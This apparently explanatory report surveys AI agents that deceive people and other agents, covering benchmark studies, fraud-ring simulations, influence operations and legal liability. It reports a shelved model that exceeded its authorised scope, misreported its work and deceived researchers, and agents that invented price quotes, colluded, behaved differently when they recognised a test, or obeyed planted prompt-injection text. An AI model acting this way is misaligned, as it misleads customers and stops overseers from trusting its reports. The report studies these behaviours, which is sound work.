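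OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said that the model performed worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

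Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. The known failures therefore involve an agent misleading the people it works for, like the agents that hid failed tasks in Guo and colleagues' tests. They don't show that the model would have manipulated customers. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. An agent that works alone for longer gives people fewer chances to notice when it misreports its work.

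### Whether the tests are contrived

A sceptic could say that the vending-machine agents were only playing a game. Andon Labs asks each model to make as much money as it can, and a model could take that as permission to bluff. No real person lost money, and people often bluff about a rival's price when they negotiate.

But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra didn't lie on the same benchmark. Companies also give sales staff similar instructions, usually without wanting them to commit fraud. And the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to deceive from users' ratings, not from an instruction to make money.

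A model may also know it is being tested, which is harder to deal with. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt and a test question when a customer complained. It was partly right, since the benchmark's description does mention dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. The model placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

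A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better than usual because it expects someone to read its emails, or worse because it believes the customers don't exist, so its conduct in the test is a poor guide to its conduct in a real business. Opus 5.5's behaviour is ambiguous. It rejected collusion about 30 times, which it would have had little reason to do if it considered everything a game, but it may have learned that testers look for cartels and pay less attention to invented quotes.

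Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs rejects the idea that a model is safe if it misbehaves only in simulations. According to TechFeed, he argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably do the same. A model that lies in simulations would also lie to a real supplier it mistook for a simulated one. This is a good reason to take the tests seriously, though it leaves open how often models would make this mistake.

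### Evidence from real businesses

Agents already run a few real businesses, but these have produced little evidence about deception. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Agents choose the stock, suppliers and prices, and customers can message them to request products. Andon Labs monitors the agents for deception, but these customers are unusually well placed to catch a lie because they work with AI, know that an agent runs the machine, and can ask colleagues what the agent told them.

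Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* goes further by having models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent businesses and sell to the public. The 15 businesses it lists have made 12 sales in total, and all 15 are losing money. With so few customers, even a fairly dishonest agent might not yet have deceived anyone.

The conditions that produced deception in training are more common. Williams and colleagues note that some companies already retrain chatbots on user feedback, which thumbs-up buttons provide for free. Nobody has shown that this retraining has made a commercial model target susceptible customers, but the standard tests in their experiment would not have revealed such targeting.

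Companies that use purchasing agents could collect better evidence themselves by comparing what they paid each supplier with the prices their agents quote in emails. Andon Labs finds lies in its simulation this way. False claims to customers would be harder to count, because a company would need an accurate record of every product and promise. Complaints alone would miss the lies that customers never discover.

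## Many agents acting together, and agents deceiving agents

An operator can run many agents separately to talk to more people, which is mainly how the Chinese dating-app studio used its thousands of personas. Agents can also work together to deceive one person in ways a single agent can't, because the target thinks they don't know each other.

### What a group adds

Agreement among strangers is good evidence only if they made up their minds independently. Suppose someone thinks an investment has a 50% chance of being sound, and each stranger who comments on it is right 70% of the time. If five independent strangers all recommend it, the chance that it is sound rises to almost 99%. If one operator runs all five accounts, the target sees the same five comments, but the chance is at most 70%, the same as after a single recommendation, and lower if the operator profits from the sale.

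Agents can also divide the roles in a scam. One makes the offer, another poses as a satisfied customer, and a third poses as an official who confirms that everything is in order. Human gangs do this too, but they have to brief their members and keep their stories consistent. Agents can read from a shared memory, so when a tactic works for one, all the others can use it at their next step. If a platform bans an account, the group loses the profile and its followers, but the operator can give the same notes to an agent running a new account.

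### Ten fraudsters among a hundred users

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much cooperation helps AI agents commit fraud. They built a simulated social network in which ten agents formed a fraud ring and 100 played ordinary users of various ages and personalities. Agents could post, like, comment and send private messages, and the ordinary users could transfer money. The ring started with a stock of posts covering 28 types of fraud, including fake investments, jobs, prizes, debts, charities and romances. A recommendation system selected the posts each agent saw, favouring recent posts and those from accounts with many followers.

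The ring's members, all run by DeepSeek-R1, defrauded 41% of the ordinary users when they could message one another and share what they had learned, compared with 17% when they couldn't. The share of private conversations that ended in fraud also rose, from 35% without this communication to 60% with it.

In one exchange, an agent selling dating coaching complained to an accomplice that its post was getting no attention. The accomplice then commented that the coaching had saved its relationships. Such comments also made a post look active, so the recommendation system showed it to more people. Two or more members of the DeepSeek-R1 ring privately approached 41% of the ordinary users, compared with only 6% for a ring run by the weaker DeepSeek-V3.

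Ren and colleagues describe the cooperation as spontaneous, but in their instructions they told the agents that they belonged to a malicious group and showed them the group's progress. The only thing the agents worked out for themselves was how to cooperate. The vending-machine agents that fixed prices had no such instructions.

A ring needed to be good at both publicity and private persuasion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 64% of its private conversations, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, but defrauded only 17% of users because it reached fewer of them. DeepSeek-R1's ring wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's. Posting a lot was not enough, since Qwen-2.5-72B's ring published more posts than DeepSeek-R1's but defrauded 2% of users.

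Longer conversations produced more fraud. DeepSeek-R1 had succeeded at fraud in 11% of its conversations after five rounds, 27% after ten and 60% after 40. These percentages all fit a total of 83 conversations, so they are probably a running count of the same ones. A running count can't fall, so its rise doesn't prove that trust was growing. But more than half of the successes came after round ten, where Yuan and colleagues stopped their simulated scams.

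The share of ordinary users defrauded also depended on which model played them. DeepSeek-V3's fraud ring defrauded 11% of users played by Qwen-2.5-32B but only 1% of those played by DeepSeek-V3. Diluting the fraudsters with more ordinary users lowered the share defrauded, but not always the number of victims. With 200 ordinary users instead of 100, the share fell from 12% to 7.5%, but the number of victims rose from 12 to 15. With 500, there were seven victims.

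The researchers then tried three countermeasures against DeepSeek-V3's ring.

| Countermeasure | Ordinary users defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on posts and chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| A monitoring agent that bans suspects | 3% | 6.7% |
| All ordinary users warn one another | 2% | 12.5% |

The effect of the labels is doubtful. The paper gives figures for this ring that range from 11% to 18% in what appears to be the same set-up without countermeasures, so a fall from 15% to 10% could be noise. The researchers think the rise in the last column shows that the agents adapted to the warnings, but the rise may be based on very few conversations. A rate of 45.8% could be 11 out of 24, and 50% could be 10 out of 20.

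Banning and mutual warnings had much larger effects. The monitoring agent read each account's public posts and comments and caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters without banning any ordinary user. It missed one that posted mostly about art and charity and only occasionally asked for money. When the remaining fraudsters could study what a banned accomplice had posted, they changed their behaviour, and the share caught fell from about 90% to about 75%. Mutual warnings worked nearly as well when only half of the ordinary users took part.

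The targets were language models, so the 41% is weak evidence of how many people would pay. Fraudsters also made up one in eleven accounts, presumably a far larger share than on a real network. The comparison between rings that could and couldn't cooperate is more informative, since both faced the same targets.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested what happens when a deceiver can replace its accounts. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, all of them agents. One deceiver controlled several of the sellers, gave each a different writing style, and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers rated their purchases. When a false seller's approval rating fell below 30%, the deceiver retired it and opened a new one, which started at 80%.

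The deceiver took less than 5% of the revenue when it ran three false sellers. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model played the buyers. Buyers therefore avoided most of the bad offers, but partly by buying less from everyone, which also hurt the honest sellers. They made poor use of the ratings, even though honest sellers had nearly perfect scores and false ones averaged 40% to 50%. Telling buyers to check prices and ratings more sceptically cut the deceiver's share by about 30% when it ran six sellers. Giving new accounts a lower starting score would presumably make it less useful for the deceiver to replace its accounts, but would also put honest newcomers at some disadvantage.

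### Political influence

Political operators have used groups of accounts for years. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' comments in the appropriate language and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, based on the client's political aims. The personas could therefore express opinions and engage selectively, as people do, instead of repeating the same slogan on schedule like a simpler bot.

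The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. The operator seemed to prefer long-term contact and moderate views to sudden popularity. The number of interactions is a weak measure of influence, because liking a stranger's post counts as an interaction even if nobody notices the like.

A later operation, described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, targeted far fewer people. Anthropic linked the network behind it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. The network also analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens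 of people in Iran.

An agent that impersonates someone's friend has that person's trust from the first message, while a scammer spends weeks building it. The agents in this network also shared a memory, stored in files that held banned words, approved sources and instructions for managing accounts, so they could keep producing material without a person directing each session. People still supervised the operation, and a committee approved content.

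Most of the influence operations in the report reached few real people. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to 6. One scored 1, three scored 2, three scored 3 and one scored 4. The operation that scored 4 was a Russian-run one in the Central African Republic that had an FM radio station. A French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with little sign of a real audience.

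Some operations had little reach because Anthropic stopped them early, and the company can't follow most content once it leaves Claude. Bans don't always end an operation. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Reach is also the wrong measure for the operation that cloned an activist, which scored two, because a conversation with one dissident could do serious harm if it revealed names or plans.

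Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of malicious swarms that would be more capable than any of these networks. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared aims while varying what they write, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Their main fear is that swarms could create a false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so a crowd of apparently independent voices could change opinions even if no single message is persuasive.

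They present these harms as conditional on how platforms rank posts and how well they detect coordination. They also cite Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran, as a reason for doubt. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that agents could overcome the cost and slowness of such campaigns. But the French agency's network already produced text cheaply and still lacked readers. Velez and colleagues' stealth chatbot also barely moved opinions in eight weeks, though it was a single assistant and so did not test the effect of many acting together.

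More than a year after that warning, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people provide strategy, local knowledge and credibility while agents produce content in volume, translate it and keep personas consistent. The Iranian opposition network fits that description well. It had persistent memory and worked across platforms, but a committee was in charge, so it did not meet the condition of little human oversight.

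### When the buyer is an agent

Agents have also begun to shop on people's behalf, which gives dishonest sellers a new kind of target. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft simulation, agents ordered meals or hired contractors from businesses represented by other agents. In some tests, a business put manipulative text in its description, such as a fake award, invented reviews or a warning that its competitors' food was contaminated. In others, it used prompt injection to plant false instructions.

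The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 was nearly as resistant. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were vulnerable to several, and the planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

Every model, however, favoured the first offer. Agents accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to deceive, accepted the first offer every time in some tests. A seller can profit more from replying quickly to such a buyer than from lying to it.

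These models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble comparing options. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation shopping sites for *CAVEAT* and gave each task exactly one best product. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time on neutral versions of the sites, but 17.3% of the time on versions that used common sales techniques, including sponsored listings, fees added late in the purchase and urgent messages. The products and final prices were identical, so the difference came entirely from how the sites presented them.

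Sponsored listings were the most harmful single technique. When one inferior product moved into a sponsored position, agents went from never buying it to buying it in 48 of 60 attempts. Most agents had already looked at it in its old position, so visibility alone doesn't explain the change.

The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better when it reasoned for longer. But it failed all 50 attempts in a catalogue of 2,112 products, because it never went past the first of 88 pages of results. It had succeeded 90% of the time on the neutral version. Li, Epperson and colleagues then added software that made the model settle the user's criteria before browsing and check its choice before paying. This raised its success rate from zero to 80%. A smaller model gained little from the same software.

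Much of this steering doesn't involve lying. A sponsored listing can be accurate, and by the definitions used so far it is manipulation only if it exploits a weakness in how the target decides, such as an agent's tendency to stop at the first acceptable option.

Seller agents can deceive buyer agents without being told to. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents repeatedly rewrote the descriptions of software tools, and two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, chose among the tools using only those descriptions. The sellers' instructions did not mention rivals or honesty. With each of the five models used as sellers, the descriptions eventually promised more kinds of data than the originals had. The sellers never interacted with the coding agents or their users.

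In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed 100 agents that traded second-hand goods for their users over 30 simulated days. They then put a test model in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. All five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, despite instructions to be truthful. Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of attempts from 71 to 107.

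Some of this was probably carelessness. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, and GPT-5.5 double-sold items more often than it considered doing so in its recorded reasoning. The buyer who gets nothing is harmed either way, but a better stock list would help a careless seller, while a dishonest one needs stricter limits.

When the instructions told sellers to exploit other traders, the share of their deals that went through with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15% to 33%. The share rose from 14% to 55% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13% to 16% for GPT-5.5. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from goods the sellers had never owned.

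Inspection could remove nearly all of that profit. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results assuming that a buyer who inspected an item before confirming the purchase would notice any problem and refuse it. Exploitative sellers then earned $18.18 a week, compared with $17.65 for sellers under ordinary instructions. Real inspections would miss some faults, and buyers can't inspect goods sent by post before confirming the purchase, but the calculation suggests that checking the item matters more than judging how honest the seller sounds.

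### How a user can lose money without reading a lie

A restaurant description can contain both a fake award, which an agent weighs as evidence along with price and menu, and a planted instruction, which is meant to replace the agent's judgement. A language model receives its user's request, its operator's rules and a seller's description all as text. Developers mark where each part comes from and train models to obey only the user and operator, but a model can still mistake a seller's words for an order and spend the user's money in the seller's interest.

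A user may not notice that their agent has been deceived. Suppose someone asks an agent to hire a background-checked plumber for under $200. The agent reads a listing that falsely promises the check, exchanges a few messages with the plumber's agent and pays. The user receives a confirmation with the correct name, date and price, but never sees the listing or the messages between the agents, which contained all the false statements. If the agent had also read planted text saying that rival plumbers were under investigation, it might repeat this to the user in good faith.

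A target's suspicion often stops a scam, as it did with many of Squire's guarded buyers. A user who delegates the whole purchase has no chance to become suspicious, so any wariness has to come from the agent. The loss can also be hard to notice afterwards, because someone whose agent bought an acceptable laptop from a sponsored listing has no reason to look for the better one on page 40.

The platform's own figures may not reveal the problem either. In *BazaarBench*, both sides confirmed 86% of deals under ordinary instructions and 83% when sellers had instructions to exploit others, so tracking only completed sales would have shown almost no difference.

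Bansal and colleagues suggest that people should keep control of high-stakes purchases. This would help most if the person approving the payment could see the original listing and a few alternatives, not just the agent's summary, because an agent deceived by a false listing will repeat the seller's claims.

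## Which laws are broken, and who answers for it

An AI agent can't go to prison or pay damages, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. When an agent deceives someone, the victim or the authorities have to find a person or company to hold responsible, such as the operator, the model's developer or an outsider who hijacked the agent. For the most serious offences, they must also prove what that person or company knew or intended, which is difficult if nobody at the company knew the agent was lying.

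### The main offences

The table lists the laws that a deceptive agent's conduct is most likely to break in the United States and the United Kingdom.

| Conduct | Law | Main elements | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements for gain | US wire fraud statute | A scheme to obtain money or property through false statements that matter to the victim's decision, using interstate or international communications | Intent to defraud |
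| | UK Fraud Act 2006 | A false or misleading statement, made dishonestly | Knowing that it is or might be false, and intending a gain or a loss |
| Impersonating an official | US false personation statute | Pretending to be a federal officer and acting as one, or demanding money in that role | Knowing that the claim is false |
| Extortion | US interstate threats statute; blackmail in English law | A demand backed by a threat, for instance to ruin someone's reputation | Intent to extort (US); a view to gain or intent to cause loss (England) |
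| Automated calls | US Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Calling with an artificial voice without the required consent | None, though damages can triple for knowing or wilful violations |
| Deceptive trade practices | US Federal Trade Commission Act | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | None |
| Price-fixing | US Sherman Act | An agreement between competitors on prices | Knowingly joining the agreement, in a criminal case |

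A fraudster can be guilty even if the victim never pays. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to prove the fraudster meant to leave the victim poorer, as long as the fraudster lied about something important to try to get the money. The UK's Fraud Act covers false statements submitted to a machine, so a seller who lies to someone's shopping agent can commit fraud even if no human reads the lie.

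In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A caller who uses one without consent can owe $500 per call, even if everything the agent says is true. The ruling doesn't help people whom an agent deceives by text, as in the WhatsApp experiment. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, federal trial courts no longer have to accept the commission's reading of the statute. California requires a live, natural voice to introduce the business and ask for consent before an automatic calling device plays its message, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers wrote that rule for recorded messages, and it is less clear how it applies to an agent that composes its replies during the call.

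Agents in Andon Labs' simulations agreed on minimum prices by email, which would be strong evidence of a price-fixing cartel if employees of competing companies had done it. But if no employee knew about the emails, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone had knowingly joined. A customer suing for overcharging could argue that a company is bound by its agent's agreements, though courts have little experience with cartels that no human joined.

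Much manipulation breaks none of these laws. A salesperson who makes a buyer feel guilty for hesitating hasn't made a false statement or a threat. Consumer law can prohibit some of this pressure as an unfair or aggressive practice, but most of it isn't a crime.

### When the operator gave the order

In directed deception, the operator's instructions are evidence of intent. The Chinese dating-app studio told its personas never to disclose that they were automated. To convict its managers of wire fraud, an American prosecutor would still have to connect that lie to users' payments, for instance by showing that users bought coins because they believed a person was replying. But there would be little doubt about who meant to deceive, and it wouldn't matter that software wrote the messages.

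The harder task is usually reaching an operator who is abroad, like the studio, or protected by local authorities, as many scam compounds are.

### A sales agent that lies over ten messages

Suppose the refurbished-laptop company from the earlier example tells its agent to sell as many laptops as it can and to be truthful. A customer asks about a $600 model for a daughter who is starting college. In its second message, the agent says the battery is new, although the company's records show that it is two years old. In the fourth, it says this is the last one in stock, when there are 40. In the seventh, it invents another buyer. In the ninth, it suggests that a parent who waits will be letting the daughter down, and in the tenth it sends a payment link. The customer pays, and nobody at the company reads the conversation.

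**The prosecutor** needs a person who intended to defraud the customer. American courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit, but here no employee lied. The agent's logged reasoning might show that it had the battery's age, but it wouldn't show what any human knew. A prosecution based on this one sale would probably fail.

The case would be much stronger if a manager read complaints about batteries in March and left the agent running because sales were good. A manager who suspected the lies and deliberately avoided reading the transcripts would also be at risk, since American courts can treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge. In England, the person making a statement only needs to know that it might be untrue, though a prosecutor would also have to prove dishonesty and persuade the court that the manager made the statement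 through the software. Since September 2025, large organisations in the UK can also be guilty of failing to prevent fraud by people who work for them. But a person must have committed the fraud, so the offence fits this example badly.

Singapore's highest court considered whose knowledge counts in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at an absurd price. The majority asked what the programmer knew when writing the program. A court applying that test to the laptop seller would look for someone who built the agent expecting it to lie, and would probably find nobody. But the programs in *Quoine* always responded to the same input in the same way. A language model can write something its operator never foresaw, so judges may prefer to ask what the operator learned while the agent was running.

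**The consumer regulator**, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has an easier task because it wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. It would have to show that the battery claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer and mattered to the purchase. The invented buyer and the false stock figure could also count as deception. The remark about the daughter contains no false claim, so the FTC would have to challenge it as unfair, which requires showing a substantial injury that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

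It is harder for the FTC to win refunds for consumers than to get an order stopping the conduct. Since the Supreme Court narrowed the agency's powers in 2021, its main way to win refunds for conduct that breaks no specific rule is to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has had a stronger power since April 2025: it can itself fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

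**The civil court** can ignore intent if the customer claims only that the laptop wasn't as described, because the company promised a new battery and delivered an old one. But the customer might recover only the $80 cost of a replacement, which is rarely worth a lawsuit. A claim for deceit could bring more, including punitive damages in some American states, but it requires a guilty mind. In California, the defendant must have wilfully deceived the victim, intending to make them act to their detriment, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes.

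### What Moffatt v. Air Canada decided

A customer can also claim that the company was careless. The best-known example involving a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But its answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

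Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed customers a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. None of these requires an intention to deceive. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also didn't accept that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against the linked page. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

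Sookman (2024) called the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, a milestone. Hedley (2024) pointed out that it came from a low-level tribunal and analysed the problem only superficially. Hedley's caution seems right. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might do better.

The reasoning would still help the laptop buyer. A company that gives an agent a sales target and never checks its claims against the stock records is arguably careless, even if nobody there wanted it to lie. But Moffatt also had a screenshot. A customer may not save the message that mattered in a ten-message conversation, and is even less likely to in one that lasts several weeks, while the company usually has the full transcript.

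California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted. Under the California Civil Code, a defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law also doesn't treat the agent's apparent intention as the company's, so a customer who claims deceit still has to prove what a person intended.

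### Who bears the loss when an agent is hijacked

A thief who plants instructions in a hotel's web page and diverts customers' deposits commits fraud and probably a computer crime. Victims can rarely recover the money from the thief, so the loss falls on the customer, the travel company whose AI agent gave out the account number, or a bank.

The customer has a good argument against the company, based on the same duty of care as in *Moffatt*. Prompt injection is a well-known risk, so a company that lets outside text change its payment details without a second check would be easier to blame than one that requires the check. American courts have faced a similar problem with hacked email. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer wired more than $700,000 to a hacker who was using the seller's email account. The appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which business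 was in the better position to prevent the fraud. If judges treat hijacked agents the same way, the operator will often bear the loss, because a customer can't inspect what the agent has been reading.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer. American law mainly protects consumers against transfers they didn't authorise, which doesn't help someone who typed in the thief's account number. The rules are less clear when a shopping agent sends the money. The user authorised the agent to buy things, not to pay a thief, but a bank could argue that the user gave the agent access to the account.

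### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act adds rules specifically for AI. It calls the company that builds an AI system the provider and whoever operates it the deployer, and one company can be both. Article 5 has banned certain forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The system must materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that all the conditions must be met, so the case of the laptop buyer with an old battery almost certainly falls outside the ban.

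Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation requires intent to harm. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the Commission's guidance as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm. But the article covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that legislators added "or the effect" to cover unintended effects. The Act's preamble also states that intent to harm is not necessary, which makes Privacy World's reading hard to defend. It is more debatable whether an agent that adopted a tactic unprompted used it "purposefully".

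The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* suggest that the Act's ban on manipulation and deception can cover chatbots. One example is a general-purpose chatbot that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm. The Commission expects the provider to build in safeguards before releasing it. The fine for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission also says that regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the penalties are so severe.

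Article 5 takes slow harm into account, since the preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, but such harm is difficult to prove. If a companion agent persuades a lonely user to spend €40 a month for two years, the user loses €960 and may also lose friendships. A regulator would have to show that the agent's manipulation caused those decisions and that the total harm was significant, even though no single payment or message looks serious. It is also uncertain how far small losses to thousands of people would add up to significant harm.

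Article 50 addresses the narrower problem of whether people know they are talking to an AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026. A law passed that summer postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, but the transparency rules went ahead, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Older systems get extra time only for labelling generated content, not for the duty to identify a chatbot, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms on its page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

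Providers must design an interactive system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this rule to agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. These agents should disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. A provider that can't predict whether an agent will interact with people should build it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show what the Commission expects.

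Article 50 doesn't cover several of the cases described earlier. It doesn't cover a scam worker who reviews ChatGPT's draft and sends it, because the victim is interacting with the worker. It also doesn't cover messages between two agents if the output isn't meant to reach a person, so a seller's agent could negotiate with a buyer's agent without identifying itself. And an agent that makes the required disclosure on the first day can flatter, pressure or mislead someone for the next three weeks without breaking Article 50. According to the guidelines, it must reveal whom it works for, but not its sales target.

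### California's rules

Since 2019, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has made it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them about the content of its messages to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Because the law requires both an intention to mislead and knowing deception, it applies much more clearly to a dating-app studio that deliberately passes bots off as people than to a company whose sales agent started lying unprompted. An operator that discloses the bot isn't liable under this law for what the bot then says, but could still be liable for fraud. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that the law doesn't give victims a right to sue.

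The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have closed some of these gaps. It would have required a bot to identify itself at first contact and to answer truthfully if anyone asked whether it was human, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. It would have covered agents like the one in the WhatsApp experiment, which denied being an AI. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

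California then passed laws for particular kinds of chatbot. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. Their operators must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The law doesn't require these reminders for adults, even if the relationship lasts for months. It also excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover the laptop seller.

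A law signed in September 2026 fills part of that gap. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business with national revenue above $500 million may not present a customer-service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if customers are likely to be misled. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent. They can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under this law. It sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. It doesn't cover an agent's other false claims, such as saying that an old battery is new.

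Only one of the Californian laws directly limits the features that make manipulation over long conversations possible, and it protects children. The California Legislature found in its *Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act* (2025) that safeguards weaken over long conversations, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2026 he signed Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT. CalMatters reports that OpenAI supported the law.

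Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companion chatbots for users under 18 must have long-term memory and push notifications turned off by default from 1 July 2027. Sessions are limited to one hour and total use to two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest in a child, or asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. Operators face civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

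Nearly all of these tactics also appear in romance scams against adults. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, which may indirectly help some adults. Adam's Law deletes the three-hour reminders for minors without setting a later start date for that change, so the reminders seem to end in January 2027, six months before the new limits begin.

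### Whether the developer should pay too

The case for developer liability is strongest when the same model deceives people in many operators' products. A laptop seller can correct its own agent, but only the developer can change how the model behaves everywhere, and it may be the only company that sees the pattern. The developer also often has more money than the operator. If victims could sue only the operator, developers would have less reason to test for deception. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), which announced AB 316, presents the law as a guardrail for responsible use.

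But the developer didn't know how old the battery was, set the sales target or decide to leave the transcripts unread. A rule that made the developer pay for every false statement would resemble making a telephone company pay for fraudulent calls, except that a telephone company doesn't write what the caller says. Developers who fear lawsuits might also block harmless uses or read more private conversations. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 say some monitoring for misuse is acceptable, but it shouldn't become general monitoring of operators.

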